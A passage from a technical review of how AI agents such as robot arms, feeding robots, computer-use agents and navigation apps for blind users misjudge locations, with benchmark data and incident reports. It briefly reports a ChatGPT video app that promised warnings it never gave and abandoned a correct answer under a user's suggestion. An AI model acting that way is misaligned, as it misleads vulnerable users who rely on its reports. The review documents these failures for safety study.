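| Release or placement at the wrong time or place | 18% |
| Movement drifting off course | 15% |
| Not following the instruction | 10% |
| Perception misalignment | 9% |
| Poor timing between planning and movement | 6% |
| Misunderstood language | 6% |

Adding the 32% and the 9% would not give the share of failures that were localization errors, because the first category covers what went wrong at the gripper and the second covers a possible cause inside the model. The categories also overlap, since Zhang and colleagues trace grasp errors mainly to drifting visual estimates and noisy depth measurements, which are perception problems. They assigned each failure to one category according to its earliest error, but two reviewers could reasonably put the same missed grasp in different categories.

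The 41% includes some errors that aren't about location, since a gripper can miss because its wrist is rotated wrongly even when its position is correct. It also leaves out some location errors, because a sponge left on the rim of the pot counts as a placement error and picking up the wrong object counts as a failure to follow the instruction. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 41%. The 180 cases are also only a small part of the failures in the study.

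None of these categories measures harm either, since a gripper can fail safely, for example by closing on air beside a sponge. The study does include a rare figure for distance. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then often missed the grasp by less than a centimetre. That is smaller than the 13.8 mm error in the previous section's worked example, so an error too small to matter when wiping a table can be enough to make a gripper miss a sponge.

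### Evidence from real arms

Tests on real robots have shown that these accidents also happen outside simulation, but the tests are too small to confirm the rates. In a pilot with a small SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues judged runs from video and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 34%). They could check only two of their eight types of limit.

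Suh and colleagues had a real WidowX arm try to put a block in a bowl, ten times per condition. It succeeded every time with normal images, nine times when the scene camera's image was black and five times when that image was frozen. It always failed when the wrist camera had either fault. The conditions ranked in the same order in simulation. As in simulation, the arm sometimes hit something else while completing the task, including in two of the nine successes with a black scene image. Freezing the image drove the simulated arm towards its joint limits, but the real arm showed no clear pattern.

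Simulated forces are less reliable than simulated positions. Fan and colleagues note that their simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, so some of the peak forces are artifacts of the software. The simulator tracks the position of every object directly, so for now a count of displaced objects is probably better evidence than a force in newtons.

None of these tests exposed a real person to possible injury. LIBERO-Safety includes simulated people and hands and ends a run on contact with them, but it measures the rate of collisions rather than injuries.

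### Linking millimetres to harm

Pointing benchmarks measure location more directly. A model receives a photograph and an instruction, such as to point to the handle of a mug or a free spot on a shelf, and its answer is correct if the point falls inside a marked region. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about scenes and can direct a separate VLA policy, can answer with points like these. The scores, like click scores for computer-use agents, don't reflect what lies next to the region. The test also ends before the robot moves, so a model may point to the handle correctly even if the policy's gripper would arrive 2 cm away from it.

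To link localization errors to physical harm, testers would have to define the correct object and the acceptable contact area before each run. They would then record where the gripper first touched something, what it touched, and how far and in which direction that point lay from the acceptable area. Direction matters because a 10 mm error towards a person's hand carries a different risk from a 10 mm error away from it. Testers would also need to record the age of the image used to guide the movement, the distance to the nearest thing that could be damaged or hurt, and the result, including force, displacement and spills. The data would have to include harmless misses as well, so that testers could work out how often an error of a given size causes harm.

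Even a complete record could mislead, since crowded scenes may cause both larger errors and more collisions. Researchers can avoid this by adding known errors themselves. In the WACO simulations described earlier, Li and colleagues rotated the robot's estimated position by up to 4 degrees, but they reported only whether the task succeeded. The same experiment with contacts recorded would show how harm grows with error. Combining that with the errors a policy makes in normal use gives

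chance of harm = sum over error sizes of (chance of that error × chance that it causes harm)

Suppose a cup of hot tea stands beside the target and, in tests with added errors, a 10 mm miss knocks it over 1% of the time and a 20 mm miss 30% of the time. If the policy misses by 10 mm in 40% of its reaches and by 20 mm in 5%, the chance of a spill is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.9% per reach. The 20 mm misses are one-eighth as common but cause almost four times as many spills, so the average error would be a poor measure of the spill risk.

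## Assistive devices and the people who depend on them

The safety tests in the previous section kept people out of the robot's reach. Assistive devices can't keep that distance, because they work at or near the user's body and the target may be the user's mouth. Users may also lack the usual ways to notice or escape an error. Someone with a spinal cord injury high in the neck may be unable to lean away from a fork or press an ordinary stop button, and a blind person can't see that an app has described a staircase that isn't there.

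Robots that feed people have produced some of the most detailed evidence. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes an arm that mounts on a wheelchair or a hospital table and stops in front of the user's mouth. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes one that puts the food inside the mouth, for people who can't lean forward to take it. Both robots use separate programs for perception and movement instead of a single VLA policy, so an error is easier to trace to one step.

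### Finding the food

With the arm built by Nanavati and colleagues, the user taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. An image model proposes three outlines of the food at that point, each with a dot showing roughly where the fork will go in, and the user picks one or taps again. The user therefore locates the food in the picture and can catch a wrong target before the arm moves.

The fork can still miss. During a five-day trial in one user's home, the team found that transport had damaged the camera's housing and changed the camera's angle. A constant offset would have been easy to correct, but the distance from camera to plate varied by around 10 cm between meals, so an angle error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) could still put the fork 5 mm off centre, enough to make some foods roll away.

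A missed bite usually causes only a delay. But the controller allows up to 50 newtons of force while the fork is skewering food, far more than at any other stage, so a hand resting on the plate would have less protection than the user's face.

### Finding the mouth

The next target is a face, and an error in locating it can send a fork towards an eye. In the home trial, light reflecting off the user's forehead made the software detect a face in the wrong place, and a caregiver fixed this by putting a cap on him. In some lighting he didn't want the robot to approach by itself, so he steered it to his mouth himself. The arm also came in at eye level whatever settings he tried.

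Placing food inside the mouth takes more precision, and the utensil hides part of the mouth from the camera. Jenamani and colleagues put one camera above the utensil and one below. They fitted a three-dimensional model of the user's head to the two images and used depth measurements from parts of the head the utensil didn't cover. The typical error was 3.7 mm, compared with 83 mm (roughly the distance from the mouth to an eye) and 110 mm for two earlier methods.

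The 3.7 mm figure is probably optimistic. It comes from images of two people with a utensil added artificially, and much the same software produced the reference position from the original images. The figure therefore measures how much the utensil disturbs the estimate, not how far the estimate is from the real mouth.

People also move while they eat. The team asked 15 people without disabilities to turn their heads, start talking or imitate a spasm as the utensil approached. A version that located the mouth only once often missed when the head turned, which is a stale-view error, and kept advancing during a spasm. A version that tracked the mouth followed the head as it turned, paused during speech and pulled back from the spasm. This version updated five to ten times per second, so a head moving at 10 cm per second would travel 1 to 2 cm between updates.

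### Moving in

Force sensing limits the harm when the position is wrong. The fork in Nanavati and colleagues' system has a force sensor, and the controller aborts the movement at 1 newton when the fork is approaching the face and at 4 newtons in most other movements. In the earlier spring model, with a combined stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the force reaches 1 newton after the fork presses 1 mm into the skin.

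The actual force can exceed the threshold because the arm needs time to stop. An arm moving at 50 mm per second that takes 50 milliseconds to stop would travel another 2.5 mm and reach 3.5 newtons. A slower approach reduces this overshoot, and users can set the speed near their mouth. A force limit protects a cheek better than an eye, since 1 newton applied through a tip of one square millimetre produces about ten times atmospheric pressure.

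A separate program checks 60 times per second that the force sensor and the stop button are connected. The arm halts if it receives no confirmation for half a second, during which it could move 25 mm at 50 mm/s.

Contact inside the mouth is normal, so a feeding robot can't stop at every touch. Jenamani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of contact: accidental contact as the utensil enters, the tongue pushing the utensil to a better place, a spasm, and a bite. When the tongue pushes or the user has a spasm, the robot switches to a compliant controller that gives way to the force. It withdraws the utensil after a bite.

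Fourteen people without disabilities tested four versions of a feeding robot while imitating someone who has spasms and needs food placed on the right side of the mouth. They were least satisfied with the version that treated any contact as a bite and withdrew. A version that recognized bites but not spasms kept moving towards its goal during a spasm and pressed significantly harder than the versions that gave way.

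For this comparison, the researchers gave each version the true type of contact, which a real device must infer from its cameras and force sensor. The team trained a classifier to do this on 3,072 contacts by six people. It scored 0.87 out of 1 on a person it had not seen, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. On contacts from the 14-person study, it scored 0.72, or 0.77 after further training on each person's own contacts. In daily use, the robot would therefore sometimes mistake one type of contact for another and respond to the wrong one.

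A robot's construction can also make it compliant. The system in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) has an extra wrist-like joint that reacts to force. Eleven people rated it the safest and most comfortable of the in-mouth robotic methods they tried.

### Releasing the bite

If a feeding robot stops in front of the mouth, the main risk at the last step is that it stops too far away for the user to reach the food. Nanavati and colleagues counted a delivery as successful if the user could eat the bite from where the fork stopped. The success rate was 94% for one participant and 100% for the others.

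The right place to put food in the mouth differs from person to person. One participant in *Feel the Bite* could bite solid food only with the left molars and could gag if a utensil pressed on the tongue. A placement error that another person would correct with the tongue could make this participant gag.

Jenamani and colleagues tested the complete system with 13 people who need help with eating, nine of whom couldn't lean forward. The participants generally rated it safe and comfortable. The main paper doesn't report how many feedings failed or how often a researcher had to step in, so the study is better evidence that users accept the system than that it is reliable.

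### Failures at real meals

Nanavati and colleagues counted problems in a study where five participants and one member of the research team, all of whom need help with eating, each ate a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria.

| Person | Bites picked up / attempts | Problems the user resolved | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 / 19 | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 24 / 37 | 2 | 10 |
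| P3 | 31 / 45 | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | 30 / 34 | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | 23 / 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Team member | 14 / 18 | 3 | 2 |

Of 182 attempts to pick up food, 137 (75%) succeeded. Users resolved 47 of the 71 problems themselves, but 22 of those 47 were P4's, whose phone often showed full-screen pop-ups over the app. Without P4, users resolved 54%. The researchers' interventions included moving the plate, straightening the fork in the gripper and restarting software, which a user eating alone might not be able to do.

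The paper mentions no injuries, but 137 bites are too few to show that the risk is low. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 137 bites, that is 2.2% per bite. At that rate, someone who eats 75 bites a day would average more than one injury a day.

In the home trial, the team member fed himself ten meals using the robot. It delivered at least 80% of bites on its own in six meals, and picked up at least 80% on its own in five. He controlled the arm directly for the remaining bites.

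A later system called FEAST lets users state preferences in speech or text, which GPT-4o turns into changes to the robot's behaviour. This makes the robot easier to adapt, but a misunderstood preference could now change how the utensil approaches the face. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a five-day home trial of FEAST with two community researchers.

### Directions for someone who cannot see them

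When an app guides a blind person, the person carries out the movement, so an error in a spoken direction can have the same result as an error by a robot. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight blind or low-vision people who used the video chat to find objects, stairs, lifts and a place to sit. The chat read labels well when they were in clear view, but its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. Two researchers stayed close by for safety.

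The app told a participant that a staircase was behind her when the camera was facing forward and there were no stairs behind her. Another answer placed the lift behind a wooden door, and when the participant asked why, the app replied that buildings are typically laid out that way. Both answers are missing-target errors. The app also cheerfully encouraged people it had already sent the wrong way. The app dates from December 2024, and newer models may do better.

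Errors about stairs are especially dangerous. In an example from *I Can See Forever!* (2025), a user reached the bottom of a staircase, but the video model identified it as the top. Mistaking the top for the bottom could make someone step forward into a drop.

Better position tracking helps, but some errors remain. In *NaviNote* (2026), 14 of 16 blind or low-vision participants reached their destination with the tested app, compared with six using an ordinary object-recognition app. Of the two who failed with the tested app, one stopped about two metres short because the phone's tracking had drifted (an offset error), and the other settled on a similar object nearby (a wrong-target error).

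Even a correct direction may be too coarse. Guidance for blind people often uses a clock face, with 12 o'clock straight ahead and 30 degrees between hours. Rounding to the nearest hour can leave an error of 15 degrees, which at 3 metres is 0.8 metres sideways, about the width of a doorway. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, reports that guidance with clock directions, distances in steps and explicit warnings is substantially harder for models than ordinary route descriptions.

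Blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Touvigation* (2026) found distances such as "1–2 meters away" hard to act on and wanted them in steps or arm's lengths. They also described directions that arrived too late while they were walking. After a two-second delay, a user walking at 1.2 metres per second is 2.4 metres past where the image was taken, so an instruction to turn left at a doorway may send them into a wall.

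### Warnings that come too late or not at all

An assistant that only answers questions can't protect someone from an obstacle they don't know about. Participants in the ChatGPT study asked the app to tell them when it saw an umbrella, a sign or something in the way. The app said it would, but it didn't alert them. One participant found the umbrella only after asking the app 18 times whether it could see it.

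*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 47 hours of video, nearly all of it from blind people. It scores warnings and announcements out of 100 for both timing and accuracy.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of an obstacle | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Warn that the user is drifting off course | 16.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 |
| Announce a crosswalk | 6.0 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
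| Report a pedestrian light | 8.7 | 28.7 | 13.3 |
| Guide the user through a physical task | 51.7 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Answer a question | 62.9 | 58.8 | 56.6 |

GPT-5's score of 18.9 reflects late and incomplete warnings as well as missed obstacles, so it doesn't mean that the model missed 81% of obstacles. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The gap between answering questions and giving warnings is more informative, since it shows that a model can describe a scene well and still be a poor guide.

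A navigation aid that gives more warnings is not necessarily better. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested two open models on street images. Qwen-VL missed obstacles in 47% of the images that contained them and gave false alarms in 30% of the images that didn't. Gemma-4 missed obstacles in 22% of the images that contained them but gave false alarms in 54% of those that didn't. A user who hears false alarms on about half of the clear stretches of pavement will probably start to ignore the warnings.

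### Checking an answer without seeing

Blind users check what an app tells them. According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), they learn which mistakes a tool tends to make, notice when a description doesn't fit the context, and often ask a sighted person when the stakes are high. In the study by Chang and colleagues, participants also relied on canes, touch and sound. One found a building's entrance by walking towards a bright area the app had pointed out and listening for people coming through the door.

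These checks miss errors that sound plausible. In a two-week study, 20 blind or low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*). The app answered 22.2% of their requests incorrectly and declined 10.8%. If both shares refer to the same requests, about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Some of the errors were in medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, which a user could not detect from the shape of the pill bottle.

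Asking again may not help either. In the ChatGPT study, the app correctly identified two grapefruit-scented bottles that a participant was holding. When she asked whether they were peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and then confidently repeated the wrong one.

A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. For *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked older models each question 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the chairs correctly every time in some scenes and never in others.

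A second model could check the first, but current checkers are weak. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on correct answers with planted faults, such as a false statement that a path was safe. The best model, GPT-5.4, identified the type of fault in 52.6% of cases, even though it could name two possibilities. Omitted evidence, which would include an unmentioned obstacle, was among the hardest faults to recognize. GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the last two rows of the table above, so GPT-5's lead there may be partly due to a similar bias.

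A system's warnings may not reach the user. ChatGPT's video mode displayed a message against using it for live navigation, but the message disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it out.

### Wheelchairs and prosthetic hands

Directions can lead to the right entrance and still be unusable for a wheelchair user if the route includes steps, so *VLAN* scores guidance for wheelchair users separately. For a wheelchair that steers itself, a small position error matters most beside a kerb or at the top of a ramp, where one wheel could go over the edge.

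Some experimental prosthetic hands use a camera to choose a grip. If the user reaches for a mug and the system targets the glass behind it, the hand may form the wrong grip. The user can usually see the mistake and pull the arm back, but a person with quadriplegia can't do the same with a robotic arm that is bringing a fork toward them.

### The harm in stopping and asking

Stopping whenever there is doubt can take away the independence these devices are meant to provide, even though it may seem the safest policy. Two people with quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, helped design the feeding robot and co-authored the paper by Nanavati and colleagues. For a long time Schrenk, who died before the home trial, let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, which draws on interviews with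 care recipients, caregivers and feeding specialists, likewise treats a meal as part of a person's social life and identity as well as a source of nutrition.

An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised the independence at meals of Ko, the team member who used it at home, from fully dependent to needing someone on standby. He was willing to take three times as long over a meal if he controlled it. If any uncertain face detection had stopped the robot for good, a caregiver would have had to finish feeding him.

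Questions also take time and attention. The feeding robot can wait for the user's approval after picking up food, before moving to the mouth, and before moving away. If each approval takes five seconds, three per bite add seven and a half minutes to a 30-bite meal. People who use voice control or a mouth joystick can't answer while chewing, so they also can't rely on those controls to stop the arm. Ko had hoped to work while eating but found the robot needed too much of his attention.

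Telling a blind user to ask someone nearby for help can also be hurtful. When ChatGPT suggested this to one study participant, she said that a blind person might feel dismissed, and that people are often afraid to reveal that they can't see. Another participant in the same study preferred no information to misleading information. An app can address both concerns by admitting that it can't see the stairs and then helping the user point the camera somewhere more useful.

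A user can stay in control without approving every step. When the researchers discussed letting Ko define the obstacles around his wheelchair, he told them to automate it. For the steps he did care about, he could choose in the app whether the robot waited for him or continued by itself. When poor light made face detection unreliable, he changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, which he could then do himself by pressing one button.

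## What incident reports show

Robots in simulation often hit things, and clinicians regularly place orders for the wrong patient, but neither finding shows that a VLA agent has injured a real person by acting in the wrong place. Reports of real accidents could show it, if a case passes three tests:

1. A system estimated a location.
2. The estimate was wrong.
3. The wrong estimate led to the harm.

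Many robot accidents fail the first test because the machine was only repeating a fixed movement. Others fail the third, as when a surgeon notices that a display is wrong and ignores it.

| Case | Did a system estimate a location? | Was the estimate wrong? | Did it lead to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi surgical navigation, 2023 recall | Yes | Yes | The recall notice reports no injury |
| TruDi injury reports and lawsuits | Yes | Alleged | Unproven |
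| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the car dragged a pedestrian |
| Worker killed by a packing robot, 2023 | Only of boxes | Apparently not | No |
| Children struck by humanoid robots, 2025 and 2026 | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Users' accounts of computer-use agents | Yes | In many accounts | Small losses in a few accounts |

Only the Cruise crash clearly passes all three tests, and the car was not a VLA agent.

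### An instrument tip in the wrong place

In sinus surgery, a surgeon works close to the eyes, brain and carotid arteries, often without a direct view of the instrument's tip. A navigation system, such as the TruDi system sold by Acclarent, tracks the instrument and shows the tip's position on a scan of the patient's head. The surgeon relies on this estimated position, much as a robot arm's movements depend on the location its software estimates. TruDi isn't a VLA agent, though, because it takes no instructions in words and moves nothing.

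The US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns one version of the TruDi software used with two models of curette, a scraping instrument. With that combination, the position of the curette's tip on the screen differed from its actual position. The notice warns of longer operations, leaks of the fluid around the brain, damage to eyesight and damage to the base of the skull. It lists 141 units and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using the curettes with the system until they had installed a corrected version.

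This is good evidence of a wrong location because the manufacturer gave the discrepancy as its reason for the recall. However, the notice reports no injury, doesn't state how far off the tip appeared, and doesn't mention AI. An ordinary programming fault, such as storing the wrong length for the curette, could produce the same error.

### Unproven claims about the same system

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reprints a February 2026 Reuters investigation into injuries during operations with TruDi. Acclarent added a machine-learning algorithm to the system in 2021. In roughly the three years before, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the addition, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. In most of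 the injury reports, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In another, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from a patient's nose. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, according to lawsuits they filed in Texas. Both claim that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and the other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

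Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed the surgeon had no idea he was near the carotid artery, but a court order keeps those records from the public.

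The recall doesn't settle the matter because it concerns curettes, while both lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen a sinus opening. The same surgeon performed both, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device.

It is also unclear whether the AI helped locate instruments. Acclarent described it as software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen. If that is all it did, another part of the system would have caused any error in the tip's position.

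### A robotaxi that misplaced a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 6 metres. A technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, attributes the dragging to a location error (Cruise, 2024).

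When the taxi's bumper hit the pedestrian, a collision-detection program used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which part of the car had made contact. At that moment the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The program therefore placed the pedestrian at the side of the car, although she was in front of it.

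A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the software had the car pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi had been still for less than a tenth of a second when it began to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. It reached 12 km/h and stopped only when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software didn't treat the spot as a place to stop.

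The software had also stopped recognizing the pedestrian as a person. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The car's next action depended on the pedestrian's position, which the software had wrong. Cruise had designed the pull-over as a safety measure, but it was safe only if the car correctly located everyone nearby.

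Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reviews the same evidence and is more critical of the car. Exponent's summary suggests that the first impact may have been unavoidable. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, points to a calculation in the body of Exponent's analysis, according to which the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and the taxi was moving at 8.2 metres per second. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is

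speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 8.2² ÷ (2 × 6.6) = 5.1 metres per second squared

A car can brake that hard on a dry road, though any delay before the brakes act means it must brake harder. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second later, a quarter of a second before the impact.

It is harder to say how much of the injury the localization error caused, because two cars had already hit the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that the pull-over made the injuries much worse. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles, according to a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2023).

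The taxi followed no written or spoken instruction and used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. A household robot with a VLA policy could still make a similar mistake. If it misjudged which side of its arm had touched someone, it might press harder into them while trying to back away.

### The worker who was carrying a box

In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man who had come to check that it was working properly. The Korea Times (2023) carried an early Yonhap news agency report, citing police, that the robot had apparently identified him as a box of peppers, which would make this a fatal wrong-target error.

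A day later, police gave a different account. An official quoted in Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* said the robot had clearly not confused a person with a box. It was a simple machine that puts boxes on pallets, and its sensors detect boxes. Security video indicated that the man had moved near the robot while holding a box, which probably triggered it. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carries the same statements.

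If the police were right, the robot detected a real box in its real position, so the case fails the second test. Locating the box more accurately would not have saved the man. The plant needed a robot that could detect a person, or a way to keep people out of the robot's reach while it could move. But this account is preliminary. Part of it comes from an unnamed official, and police were still checking the machine for defects at the time.

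Prosecutors have described other robot-arm accidents in which safeguards were missing or disabled. Queensland's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2026) summarizes a case in which an arm restarted and broke three of a worker's ribs. The office notes a lack of isolation, the practice of cutting off a machine's power before anyone approaches it. In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* describes a packing arm that killed a man in 2017 as he tried to clean a sensor. Someone had deliberately disabled or bypassed safety features, including fencing and an automatic power cut-off.

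### Humanoid robots on stage

Humanoid robots have struck at least three children at public shows in China since November 2025. Hu (2026) describes two of these cases in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai. At a science museum in Xiangyang, a staff member demonstrating a robot misjudged the safe distance, and the robot's kick hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. At a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026, a boy climbed over a safety cordon despite repeated warnings, and a robot's leg hit him during a martial-arts routine. The rental company said the robot could not stop a routine promptly once it had received the command.

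Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that a Unitree G1 robot hit a child with a spinning kick while the child was watching a demonstration in Xinjiang. The child was not seriously injured, and engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

None of these accounts suggests that the robot had estimated where the child was. A robot performing a fixed routine kicks towards the same place whether or not someone is standing there, so better aim would not help. It would help more to keep the audience further away, limit the force of the movements and give the operator a stop button that works mid-routine.

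Sensors that detect people could help too, but Zhou Di, an engineer quoted by Hu, warns against relying on them. In a crowd, people block the sensors and children run about unpredictably. A robot operator told Hu that the job requires no licence and that a quick learner can pick it up in an hour or two.

### Misclicks in users' own words

Users of computer-use agents report many cases of agents acting in the wrong location, but the harm is usually small. For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) screened 1,850 Reddit posts, kept 221 that described problems with these agents, and interviewed 14 users.

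Many of the complaints match errors that benchmarks measure. One interviewee found that accuracy fell as buttons got smaller. Another laid grid lines over the screen to help the agent, but it still often got one coordinate right and the other wrong. An agent working in a Google spreadsheet kept selecting the wrong column, often one next to the correct column. Another agent opened the work app Feishu instead of the Edge browser because the two look alike. Agents also missed buttons that appeared for only a few seconds, because each step could take about five seconds.

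One complaint is detailed enough to suggest a cause. A user reported that the agent announced a click at (637, 20), but the click went to (1274, 40). Both coordinates were doubled, which points to the kind of scaling bug described earlier, perhaps on a display that uses two physical pixels for each unit of screen position.

Most of the other accounts don't have enough detail to tell a misclick from a misunderstanding. In one, a user wanted flights on the 19th and 26th, but the agent selected the 18th and 27th. Those dates are usually next to the right ones on a calendar, so the agent may have clicked the neighbouring squares. But a constant offset can't explain both errors, because one date is a day early and the other is a day late.

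The losses in these accounts include an accidental order for two items and a screen recording that an agent stopped by mistake. The recording story may be a retelling, since it resembles one Anthropic told in 2024 about its own demonstration. The closest any account came to physical danger was one interviewee's worry that a wrong click could unlock a car or switch it off. The interviewee had tried an agent on the car's settings screen, where it failed to recognize the heated-seat icon.

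Zhang and colleagues looked for complaints, so their numbers don't measure how often agents fail. The agents they discuss also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones click more accurately.

### No confirmed injury from a VLA agent

None of these incidents is a confirmed injury caused by a VLA agent's localization error. An incident database could contain a case that never reached the news or the courts, but it would be hard to find because databases rarely classify accidents by this kind of cause.

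NHTSA lists the Cruise recall under electrical systems and self-driving software, and the FDA lists the TruDi fault as a software design change, so a search for "localization error" would probably miss both. A search for robots that mistake people for objects would find the first report of the South Korean death, but police contradicted that report a day later.

A raw count of database entries would not help either, because some entries involve no accident. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *South Korea Launches AI-Enabled Construction Robot Research Hub* (2026), has an AI-written summary and covers a planned research centre meant to make construction work safer. It describes no injury.

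The lack of a confirmed case may mean that such injuries are rare, that few VLA robots work close to people yet, or that nobody has investigated an injury closely enough to identify a localization error as the cause.

### What the records leave out

Incident reports rarely say how often people used the system. There were about 8 reports on TruDi in the three years before Acclarent added AI to it and at least 100 in roughly four years afterwards, about nine times as many per year. If surgeons used it nine times as often in the later period, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity can also lead to more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about the same event.

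Injury counts for humanoid robots also depend on how much the robots are used. Hu cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would exceed 10 billion in 2026. With that much growth, injuries could rise even if each show became safer. A lawyer quoted in the article says insurers have almost no past claims from which to set prices.

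Near misses usually leave even less of a record. A robot arm that stops 2 cm from someone's hand causes no injury to report, and a surgeon who notices that the instrument tip is displayed in the wrong place may stop looking at the screen. The FDA's database includes some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but only those that someone chose or was required to report. The hospital researchers could count near misses because ordering software records every cancelled order. Developers of computer-use agents could similarly count the clicks that users reverse within a few seconds.

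When a company keeps detailed logs, outsiders may not see them. Medtronic's heart monitors, which use AI software, were the subject of at least 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Without the recordings, outsiders can't tell whether the reports or the company's review is more accurate.

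First reports can also omit the most important part of an accident. According to Koopman, Cruise's reports to the road-safety regulator one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by the morning after the crash. The 30-day report included it. A database built from the first two reports would have recorded a collision caused by another driver but not the movement that resulted from the localization error. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted in places. The lawyer in Hu's article notes that robot shows often have no trusted third party to establish fault the way traffic police do after a car crash.

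To identify a localization error, an investigator needs to know where the agent estimated its target to be. Suppose a robot reaching for a cup closes its gripper on someone's finger. It may have aimed slightly to one side of the cup, mistaken the finger for the handle, reached for a cup that was no longer there, or acted on an image from before the hand arrived. A report that describes only the injury would not show which of these errors occurred.

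Cruise's software stored the tracked positions of nearby objects, which Exponent could compare with the video. Most VLA policies don't produce estimates of object positions. An investigator could rerun the policy on the saved images, but a flow-matching policy may produce a different movement the second time. To reproduce the original movement, the investigator would also need the instruction, the joint positions, the exact model version and the random noise the policy started from.

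## Estimating how likely a location is to be wrong

To stop a wrong click or grasp before it happens, the agent or a program monitoring it needs an estimate of how likely the location is to be wrong. For clicks, researchers can ask the model for this estimate, derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer, or run the model several times and check whether the locations match. Most robot policies don't output a location, so robotics researchers usually estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed instead.

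### Asking the model, or asking it ten times

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared these approaches on ScreenSpot-Pro using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model made one click per item, and every method scored that same click.

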